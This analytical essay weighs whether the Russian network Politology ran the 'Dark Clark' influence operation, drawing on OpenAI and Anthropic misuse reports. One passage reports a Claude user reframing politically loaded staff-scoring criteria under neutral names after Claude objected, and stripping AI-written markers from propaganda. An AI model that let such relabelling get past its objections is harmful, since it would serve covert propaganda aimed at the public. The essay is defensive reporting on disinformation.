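Lautman reports that the operators "repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and Wagner". She does not say what they asked, and how strongly the questions suggest that Dark Clark was Politology's work depends heavily on their purpose.

Politology's staff would have had good reason to ask what foreign journalists had written about them. By March 2026 they knew that somebody had stolen their documents, and they were preparing to leave an office whose address the press had published. Politology also paid for access to ChatGPT. But a competitor might have asked the same question out of curiosity, or to find out how Politology had been caught. Questions about what Politology was and who ran it would point towards an outsider or a new recruit, because experienced staff would already know.

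Using the name "Politology" reveals little about whether someone works for the network. Its members call it the Company, and outsiders know it as Politology from American sanctions and press coverage. But an employee searching for that coverage would also have to use the outsiders' name.

The interest in Wagner reveals little more. MercoPress introduces the network as a successor to the Wagner Group, so anyone following the story would come across both names. Politology's staff also had reason to follow Wagner because one of their projects served the group in the Central African Republic.

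It would also help to know how often the operators asked about other Russian organisations. If they asked just as often about half a dozen competitors, they were probably keeping up with their profession, whereas questions about only Politology and Wagner would suggest a more personal interest. The questions show that the operators cared about Politology, but it could have been a rival or former employer rather than their own organisation.

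### Four explanations for the clues

The operators could have been a unit of Politology, or contractors or its former employees working for somebody else. They could also have been a separate Russian group that took credit for whatever it found, or a rival that followed press reports about Politology. The table compares how well each possibility explains the clues.

| What the operators did | Politology unit | Contractor or former employee | Separate group taking credit | Group following a rival in the press |
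|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed the collar story | Natural, if Politology placed it | Natural, as past work | Possible, since the story was public | Easy after April 2026 |
| Claimed the graffiti | Natural, if it was the same graffiti | Natural, as past work | Possible, since anyone could see it | Easy after April 2026 |
| Asked about Politology and Wagner | Plausible, to check for exposure | Plausible, to follow a client or old employer | Needs a further reason | Very natural |
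| Claimed unrelated events | Plausible | Plausible | Very natural | Plausible |

If a Politology unit ran Dark Clark, that would explain all of this without any coincidence. Politology had reportedly left both Argentina and Bolivia by the end of 2025, but this is not a strong objection, because Dark Clark's operators worked from Russia and hired local people through an invented employer. A network that had lost its teams abroad might well have started working this way. Politology also may not have withdrawn completely, if Dmitrii Novikov did belong to it.

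The same departure also makes it plausible that former employees were behind Dark Clark, since it could have left people with Latin American experience looking for new clients. They would have had reason to list the Argentine campaign among their achievements and to watch for news of their old employer. Most of Politology's consultants appear to be contractors, so there may be little practical difference between working for the network and being loosely connected to it.

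Some Russian influence work goes to commercial firms. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes activity from Russia, aimed at Africa and Britain, that "appeared consistent with an operation run by a marketing company". Dark Clark could have been a similar commercial operation, and none of the published clues counts against this explanation. This matters for the claim about the SVR because a contractor who once worked for Politology may have been working for somebody else in 2026.

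If a separate group ran Dark Clark and claimed credit for whatever it could find, that would easily explain the false claims, but the group would have had no obvious reason to keep asking about Politology. It would also have needed a superior who rarely checked its claims. The operators evidently thought they had one, since they reported successes that were not theirs.

A rival group that followed Politology in the press would have an obvious reason for the questions, and it could have learned about the collars and the graffiti from the same coverage. But it would then have claimed successes that newspapers had just attributed to someone else. This would be especially risky if both groups had the same sponsor, who might remember hearing about the collars from Politology in 2024.

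On balance, the clues fit people with current or past ties to Politology somewhat better than people with none. They hardly help distinguish an employee from a contractor.

### Taking credit for other people's work

Dark Clark's operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, which weakens their claims to the collars and the graffiti. If a group claims anything that might please its boss, its claim to the collar story shows little more than that it had heard of the story. The same claim would be nearly conclusive from a group that only ever reported its own work.

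Peruchon and colleagues found that Politology's staff also took credit for other organisations' achievements and left out their own failures in the leaked documents. The staff claimed a decisive role in the creation of the Alliance of Sahel States, the bloc that Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger formed in September 2023. They also claimed responsibility for Mali's new mining code, and said that their media campaign had contributed to Niger's decision to take a uranium licence away from the French company Orano. The governments had their own reasons for all three decisions.

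Anyone who runs covert campaigns for a distant funder has a reason to exaggerate the results, and the funder can seldom check. An official in Moscow or St Petersburg has no easy way to find out why a school in Lima held an event or who painted a wall in Buenos Aires. Thomas Rid, who studies disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, argued in Foreign Affairs in 2024 that another Russian contractor, the Social Design Agency, had also exaggerated its effect. If most such groups inflate their results, the fact that both of these groups did so is little evidence that they are the same.

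Politology used code names for its projects, including "Magadan" for an anti-Western media campaign and "Lipetsk" for work in the Middle East. It also had its own way of setting out plans, results and prices. OpenAI had the drafts of Dark Clark's reports, and the consortium had hundreds of pages of Politology's. If the drafts used the same code names or the same unusual layout, that would be much better evidence of a link than exaggeration such as the claim about dog collars. Antoniuk, NPR and Lautman do not mention any such match in their accounts.

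### Targets, themes and methods

Dark Clark and Politology both worked on Argentina and Bolivia, and both tried to damage Ukraine's reputation. The overlap in countries is some evidence of a connection, because Argentina and Bolivia are the two places in the region where Politology is known to have sent teams. But Argentina was an obvious target for any Russian group, given Milei's early support for Kyiv, and Dark Clark was also active in Peru and Ecuador. The lack of any record of Politology in those two countries is only weak evidence against a connection, since most of the leaked files date from 2024 and the operation in Peru took place in 2026.

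The resemblance is closer in how the two groups portrayed Ukraine. In Africa, Politology's head of analysis, Sergei Klyukin, coordinated a campaign called "Ukraine is a country that supports terrorists in Africa", according to Peruchon and colleagues. The stories about the Lima schools accused Ukraine of spreading extremist ideology in Latin America. Both portrayed Ukraine as spreading violent politics to a region far from the war. This similarity is more specific than general hostility to Kyiv, but Russian officials had been calling Ukraine a Nazi state for years, and any propagandist could have applied the idea to Latin America.

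Both groups also tried to get fabrications into real media and used people who did not know whom they were helping. In Argentina, Politology paid for articles through intermediaries. In its best-known success, Dark Clark got coverage without paying editors by tricking schools into staging an event that journalists then reported as news. One group can easily use both methods, so the difference does not rule out that the same people were behind both operations.

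The Social Research Center (SRC) is harder to match with Politology's known work in the region. Politology carried out polls and political research for its own campaigns, whereas the SRC paid researchers to study the Indian diaspora and published the results. Prigozhin's earlier operations in Africa are a better comparison. In 2021 the US Treasury sanctioned the Association for Free Research and International Cooperation, which it described as a front for those operations, for sponsoring phoney election-monitoring missions. People from Prigozhin's circle therefore had experience with institutions that looked independent, but so did many of their competitors.

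### Other Russian groups in Latin America

Politology has had Russian competitors in the region for years. On 7 November 2023 the US State Department accused Russia of financing a disinformation campaign across Latin America. It named the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Russian company that sells influence campaigns, the company Structura, and the Institute for Internet Development. According to the department, a team in Russia would prepare material and pass it to editorial staff in Latin America, who would adapt it for local media. The aim was to weaken support for Ukraine and stir up hostility to the United States and NATO.

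That description fits Dark Clark about as well as Politology's record does. The State Department's list of targets included Argentina, Bolivia, Ecuador and Peru, the four countries that Lautman names. It also described people in Russia working through local staff to hide the material's origin from readers. If OpenAI had reported only Dark Clark's targets and methods, the SDA would have been as good a suspect as Politology.

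Later American actions concerned the SDA's work elsewhere more than its plans for Latin America. In March 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned the SDA, Structura and the men who ran them, and said they had acted at the direction of Russia's Presidential Administration. In September 2024 the Justice Department seized 32 web domains from a campaign the companies had run, which included imitations of well-known news sites. The department named Kiriyenko, the Kremlin official who may also have a say in Politology's work, among the people directing the campaign. These actions show that the SDA was a substantial operation with official backing, but they show much less about how far it carried out the Latin American campaign that the State Department had described.

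The evidence about who directs the SDA points to Kiriyenko's office, not the SVR. If the SDA, rather than Politology, was behind Dark Clark, the attribution to the SVR is therefore probably wrong too.

No known clue points specifically to the SDA, while the collars, the graffiti and the questions all point to Politology, however weakly. The SDA matters because it shows that any of several Russian actors could be behind an operation against Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, so Politology should not be presumed responsible from the start. Linvill, the Clemson researcher, told NPR that "Russians are constantly engaging in these sorts of active measures".

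Russian influence operations that use ChatGPT also overlap. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, describes an operation called "No Bell", probably of Russian origin, whose ChatGPT accounts produced articles about African politics. The articles praised Russia and criticised Ukraine, Britain and the United States. Facebook pages posing as news outlets in South Africa, Ghana, Kenya and Angola published some of them. Politology spread similar messages on the same continent, yet OpenAI gave No Bell its own name, so similar themes and the use of ChatGPT are not enough to treat two operations as one.

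### The International Burke Institute

A fake research centre is not distinctive either, since OpenAI had exposed another Russian one, the International Burke Institute, in August. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the institute claimed on its website, registered in February 2025, that Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky were among its experts.

OpenAI checked a sample of 36 articles that the site linked to its experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. Some carried the wrong author's name, including a piece on migration that the site attributed to an Australian professor of food science. Other articles showed signs of translation from a Slavic language. One referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light instead of the German "Ampel".

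*The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* adds that the institute listed at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, Brandt's own organisation, none of whom had heard of it. The institute disputed the press coverage in an unsigned statement but did not address UNICEF's denial of a partnership that the institute's website still claimed. Meta, which took down related activity on Facebook and Instagram, found that the operators had also tried to plant fabricated papers by fictitious authors on real academic sites.

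The operators of the Burke Institute and those of the SRC wrote to ChatGPT in Russian, used VPNs and used a research body as a front. Both groups did most of the work on these fronts without ChatGPT. One Burke operator repeatedly asked for summaries in Russian of what a group of Telegram channels had been doing, which is a little like the paperwork that Dark Clark's operators produced for their superiors.

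The differences are at least as large:

| | International Burke Institute | Social Research Center |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Western countries | Latin America |
| Published work | Mostly copied, in the sample OpenAI checked | Much of it original |
| Use of real people | Listed experts without their knowledge | Paid researchers who seem not to have known who employed them |
| Political message | A "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia | Mostly research on India and its diaspora |
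| Main use of ChatGPT | Social media posts | Internal reports |

OpenAI did not name an organisation behind the Burke Institute. It could not determine how the operators in Russia were related to a handful of real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences. Because the organisation is unknown, the case is not evidence that research fronts are typical of Politology or of one of its rivals. But at least one Russian group was running such a front at about the same time, for a different audience and in a different style. There is no evidence that Politology also ran the Burke Institute, and unless it did, the SRC is at best a very weak clue that Politology was involved.

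### An illustration with invented numbers

A calculation with invented figures shows how much the strength of a clue matters. Suppose that before looking at the collars, the graffiti or the questions, an analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Politology ran Dark Clark. The other 70 per cent covers every other possible author, including the SDA, contractors and unidentified groups.

The analyst then estimates how much more likely a clue would be if Politology was responsible than if it was not. This ratio matters more than how well the clue fits Politology, because a clue that fits every suspect equally well doesn't change the probability. A 30 per cent chance equals odds of 3 to 7. If the clue is three times as likely if Politology was responsible, the odds become 9 to 7 and the probability rises to 9 ÷ 16, or 56 per cent. If it is one and a half times as likely, the odds become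 4.5 to 7 and the probability rises to 39 per cent.

The last column of the table multiplies the result by 85 per cent, the invented figure used earlier for the SVR's control of Politology.

| How much likelier the clue is if Politology ran Dark Clark | Probability that Politology ran it | Probability that Politology ran it and the SVR controls Politology |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 39% | 33% |
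| 3 times | 56% | 48% |
| 10 times | 81% | 69% |

A moderately strong clue would make Politology the probable author, but the full chain to the SVR would remain slightly less likely than not. The whole chain would become probable with a clue ten times more likely to appear if Politology was responsible than if it wasn't. A dated memo might be that strong if it showed the operators claiming both the collars and the graffiti before anyone had publicly tied them to Politology. A claim copied from a newspaper after April 2026 would be weaker evidence and belong nearer the top of the table.

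An operator who had read one long article about Politology could have produced the collars, the graffiti and the questions, so they are not independent evidence. Multiplying the odds separately for each would make the case look much stronger than it is.

The result also depends on the starting estimate. An analyst who starts at 15 per cent, perhaps because so many Russian groups work in the region, reaches only 35 per cent with the clue that is three times more likely. Doubt about the SVR's control lowers that to 29 per cent.

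The last column does not give the total probability that the SVR was responsible for Dark Clark, because the calculation leaves out the possibility that the agency used a different organisation.

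## What Politology's use of ChatGPT and Claude adds

People working for Politology used ChatGPT in the same months as Dark Clark's operators. Politology's use became public in July 2026, three months before OpenAI announced the Dark Clark bans. In September Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported on a Politology operative in Africa, and in October journalists described a second leak of the network's documents. These disclosures make it possible to compare Politology's habits with Dark Clark's.

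### Two invoices and a flat in Madrid

The July investigation, INPACT's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026), began with invoices from April and May for basic subscriptions to the two chatbots, which each cost a little over €20 a month. The billing address was a residential building on Madrid's Gran Vía where tourists can rent flats, so it hardly identifies anyone. But INPACT, the group behind All Eyes on Wagner, traced the two email addresses on the invoices to Artur Tevosyan, Politology's coordinator in the Central African Republic.

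The identification looks fairly reliable. Tevosyan is a Russian in his late twenties who studied in France and ran a translation business in Paris until the end of 2025. One of the email addresses contains a pseudonym he had used when translating a French book about Emmanuel Macron.

One ChatGPT subscriber's invoice was in the name of another man, who had worked at the French embassy in Bangui until January 2026. Media affiliated with Politology began smearing him in March. INPACT sees the use of his name as "a direct link" to the SVR's operations against the embassy. The name suggests that the subscriber knew about the smear campaign and was amused by it, but it is not evidence of the SVR's involvement.

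When INPACT shared the invoices with OpenAI, the company linked them to a group of ChatGPT accounts, some already inactive, and suspended the accounts. A representative said the users had mostly translated and summarised press reviews about the Central African Republic and done open-source research. INPACT points out that requests like these would rarely trigger a chatbot's safeguards.

Lautman mentions the investigation but adds that it did not establish whether the accounts were connected to Dark Clark. INPACT could hardly have done so in July, when Dark Clark was not yet public. OpenAI was much better placed to check. By July it could tie a set of accounts to a known Politology coordinator, and it could compare their payment details and connection data with those of Dark Clark's accounts. A clear match would have been a strong reason to name Politology. In October OpenAI still could not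 determine whether one organisation was behind both, so it probably had no such match.

This is slight evidence against a close tie between Tevosyan and Dark Clark, but very weak evidence about Politology as a whole, because a coordinator in Bangui and a team in Russia would have no reason to share an account or a bank card.

### The Claude account in Bangui

INPACT had also alerted Anthropic, which published its findings in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The company had removed the account of a Russian speaker in Bangui who produced daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that Wagner created and funded in 2017. Anthropic does not name this person, but it is probably Tevosyan, given INPACT's tip and the similar job description, though he may have had colleagues.

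The user supplied the topics and talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts, posts and briefings. The user told Claude to insert pro-Russian and anti-French messages and to remove formatting that would reveal the text was AI-written. Most of the activity Anthropic sampled supported Wagner and the country's government, and attacked France and the opposition. The operation also coordinated with the Russian state outlets RT, Sputnik Afrique and TASS.

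Some of the work went beyond propaganda. The user kept updating files on opposition politicians and forged government documents, including communications from the gendarmerie and the defence ministry. The user also asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the user attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

On 26 September an opposition platform in the Central African Republic called for an investigation into the operation, according to Executive Digest's *Oposição centro-africana pede investigação sobre operação russa com uso de IA* (2026). The platform was responding to Anthropic's report, so its request is not further evidence of who ran the operation. An investigation could produce such evidence, for example by examining the radio station's payroll, but the campaign supported the government, so the government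 has little incentive to investigate.

### "State-aligned" and "state-directed"

Anthropic went much further in its attribution than OpenAI did with Dark Clark. It linked the user to Politology, judged that this person was the network's local media coordinator, and called the operation "a Russian state-directed covert operation". Earlier in the same case study, however, it called the operation "state-aligned", which is a weaker claim because an operation can share a government's aims without taking its orders.

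The evidence Anthropic published fits something in between. Working with state media and with the Russian House, a cultural centre in Bangui, shows coordination with Russian state bodies, but not that any of them gave the orders. Anthropic seems to base its claim of state direction on the SVR's reported control of Politology.

Anthropic's claim that the SVR controls Politology is almost certainly second-hand. Anthropic writes that Politology is "assessed to have come under the control of" the SVR in late 2023, but doesn't say who made the assessment. INPACT and its partners had published the same date in February, and Anthropic's investigation started with a tip from INPACT. Anthropic is therefore probably not an independent source for SVR control. It also describes Politology as the influence branch of "Africa Corps/Wagner", although Africa Corps is a separate organisation under the defence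 ministry.

Anthropic was more careful elsewhere in the report. It traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency but said it could not confirm who the agency's customers were and had found no evidence of government direction. In another case, hackers used Claude to attack Ukrainian government and military targets. Anthropic wrote that its attribution was "consistent with public reporting linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard". The American and British governments attribute that group to the SVR, but Anthropic does not mention the SVR in its account of the hackers.

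OpenAI's Dark Clark report names no Russian government body or intelligence agency, as Johnson reported in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026). OpenAI was more cautious than Anthropic partly because its evidence was less specific. Anthropic had a tip about a particular person, a city, and a radio station that appears in Politology's budget documents, while OpenAI had accounts behind VPNs and an employer who did not exist. With a comparable tip about Dark Clark, OpenAI might have named an organisation too.

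### What the use of a chatbot can show

So many propagandists use chatbots that using one does not identify a group. OpenAI has exposed one Russian operation apparently run by a marketing company and another behind the International Burke Institute. Anthropic found Russian state media using Claude to fabricate claims about Moldova's president before the September 2025 election.

Even signs of a Russian superior are not unusual. INPACT reports that in what appears to be the No Bell operation in Africa, some prompts contained instructions or comments in Russian that seemed to come from a boss.

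The details of how people use a chatbot are more informative:

| | ChatGPT accounts tied to Tevosyan | Claude account in Bangui | Dark Clark's ChatGPT accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region of interest | Central African Republic | Central African Republic | Latin America |
| Main reported use | Translating and summarising press reviews | Radio scripts, posts and briefings | Reports to a superior |
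| Managing local staff | Not reported | Contracts, performance scores, dismissals | Wage scales, hiring, dismissals |
| Forgeries | Not reported | Government documents | "Leaked" documents and audio scripts |

The user in Bangui most closely resembles Dark Clark's operators in how they managed staff. The user had Claude write employment contracts, job descriptions and a three-strike dismissal procedure, then scored employees' articles and asked Claude whom to keep and whom to fire. When Claude objected to the political criteria in the scoring system, the user gave them neutral names and continued. According to Johnson, Dark Clark's operators also discussed pay, hiring and firing in their reports. This led OpenAI to conclude that they probably controlled the Social Research Center (SRC), rather than merely working there or watching it.

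In both cases, Russians used a chatbot to help run a local organisation that hid their role from the public. But the contracts in Bangui required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", so the employees there knew whom they were serving, while the SRC's researchers apparently did not. Any manager with a small staff and a chatbot might ask it for help with pay and dismissals, so the resemblance adds only a little to the case for Politology.

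Johnson reports that the operators asked ChatGPT about Politology "far more" than about any other Russian organisation. This suggests a particular interest in the network, more than routine monitoring of competitors. That interest could still come from either Politology's own staff, worried about exposure, or a rival reading the coverage of the first leak.

### The second leak and the rules on AI

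The security memo of 24 March 2026 comes from the October 2026 leak, which consists of hundreds of documents much more recent than those sent to The Continent. INPACT verified the documents with the Dossier Center, another member of the original consortium. All Eyes on Wagner describes three memos from March and May 2026 in which Politology planned how to protect itself after the first leak. The company planned to split its departments by task, restrict access to information and keep each unit's data separate.

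The memos treat chatbots as another way for secrets to get out. Politology restricted access to AI systems and set these rules for staff:

- They must remove personal identifiers and other sensitive details from anything they give a language model.
- They may use a temporary session for a one-off sensitive question.
- They may not enter confidential data even in a temporary session, and must delete the session straight afterwards.

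Politology also decided to run AI models on its own hardware. This is the most effective of the measures because a company that provides a chatbot over the internet receives everything its users type. Deleting a session may protect the text from someone who later breaks into the account, but the provider has already received it. A model on Politology's own computers would keep the text from OpenAI and Anthropic. The network recognised that this carried other risks, including malware, configuration errors and people gaining physical access to the machines.

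Had Dark Clark's operators written their reports on a private model, OpenAI would have missed most of the operation.

### Whether Dark Clark's operators ignored the rules

Dark Clark was active before and after Politology's security team started writing its memos. In March, fact-checkers at Lupa Media examined a TikTok video that falsely accused Ecuador's government of using shell companies to recruit people to fight for Ukraine. Johnson lists this fact-check among those that appear to respond to Dark Clark. In May, during protests in Bolivia, the operators released a fake recording of a water company employee saying the government was about to cut off La Paz's water. The emails to schools in Lima went out the same month.

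The operators must have reported on the Lima emails after sending them, so those reports came at least five weeks after the 24 March memo. They also claimed credit for coverage in the Polish press. If they meant the 2 July article, they were still using ChatGPT in July, after all three memos.

The reports would have been hard to reconcile with Politology's rules because they covered a secret front organisation, its wages and a fake government email address. Removing the sensitive details would have left very little to report. If the operators belonged to Politology, they either broke the rules or had not received them. The rules may date from May, and a plan to buy hardware and train staff can take months to carry out.

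Politology's people were not especially disciplined. Tevosyan's subscriptions in April and May do not prove a breach of the rules, which allowed some use of outside chatbots. The Claude account is better evidence, because its user worked on forged ministry documents and files on opposition politicians, which a security officer would want to keep away from an American company. Anthropic's report covers cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and INPACT's tip followed invoices from April and May, so the user was probably still active after the March memo.

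Even so, the Bangui case may not be representative of the rest of the network. Politology was planning to isolate its long-running project for Wagner in the Central African Republic from its "special projects", and staff there may have worked under looser rules. A team in Russia would have been closer to the people who wrote the memos.

The rules are therefore modest evidence against Politology's responsibility. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a Politology team had a two in three chance of writing such reports despite the rules, while a group without any rules would certainly have written them. An analyst who had put the probability of Politology's responsibility at 56 per cent, or odds of 9 to 7, would lower it to 46 per cent, or odds of 6 to 7. If Politology's staff almost always ignored their security officers, the probability would barely change.

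A contractor or former employee fits more easily, because such a person might know about the Milei collar story and follow news of Politology without having received a memo from its security team. But this makes an outside connection only somewhat more likely than it looked before, and it does not identify the client.

### The expansion to India

All Eyes on Wagner reports that Politology has expanded and now targets Europe, the Middle East and India. India was also the SRC's stated subject. If Politology was starting to work on India, a centre that studied Indian communities and interviewed experts could have provided contacts and knowledge. This would help explain why the operators paid for research that did nothing to harm Ukraine.

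The sources do not appear to make this connection. Johnson, Antoniuk and Lautman wrote about Dark Clark more than two weeks before the expansion became public, so they could not have compared the two. INPACT could have, because OpenAI had already published its report, but INPACT's *Breached* and *Down With Trump* (2026) both introduce the expansion without referring to the SRC or Dark Clark.

The resemblance is also loose. The SRC employed Latin Americans to write about Latin America's ties with India, whereas a campaign that targets India tries to influence people in India or opinion about it. Russia has courted India for decades, and many Russian organisations would find the subject useful.

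More coincidences of this kind are easy to find. Ilya Savelyev, the SVR officer who reportedly deals with Politology's managers, once held diplomatic posts in Madrid and Mumbai and now directs a research centre that covers the BRICS countries, including India and Brazil. Diplomats serve in many places, and nothing published connects him with the SRC, but someone already convinced that the SVR ran Dark Clark could take his background as a sign that the SRC was his idea.

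The October leak could provide much better evidence than a shared interest in India, because it covers some of the months when Dark Clark was active. The Continent's files stop in November 2024, but some of the newer documents concern the American war with Iran, which began at the end of February 2026. INPACT counted 178 documents that mention the United States and 45 that mention Donald Trump. Searching the same files for Mia Clark, the Social Research Center or the Lima schools would directly test whether Politology was involved.

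INPACT had those names from 8 October, 19 days before it published *Breached*. A match would have been a major finding, but neither article's introduction mentions one, which is mild evidence against a connection. However, the leak may not include the department responsible for Latin America, especially if Politology had begun to separate its units' data. INPACT is also still publishing the documents in instalments.
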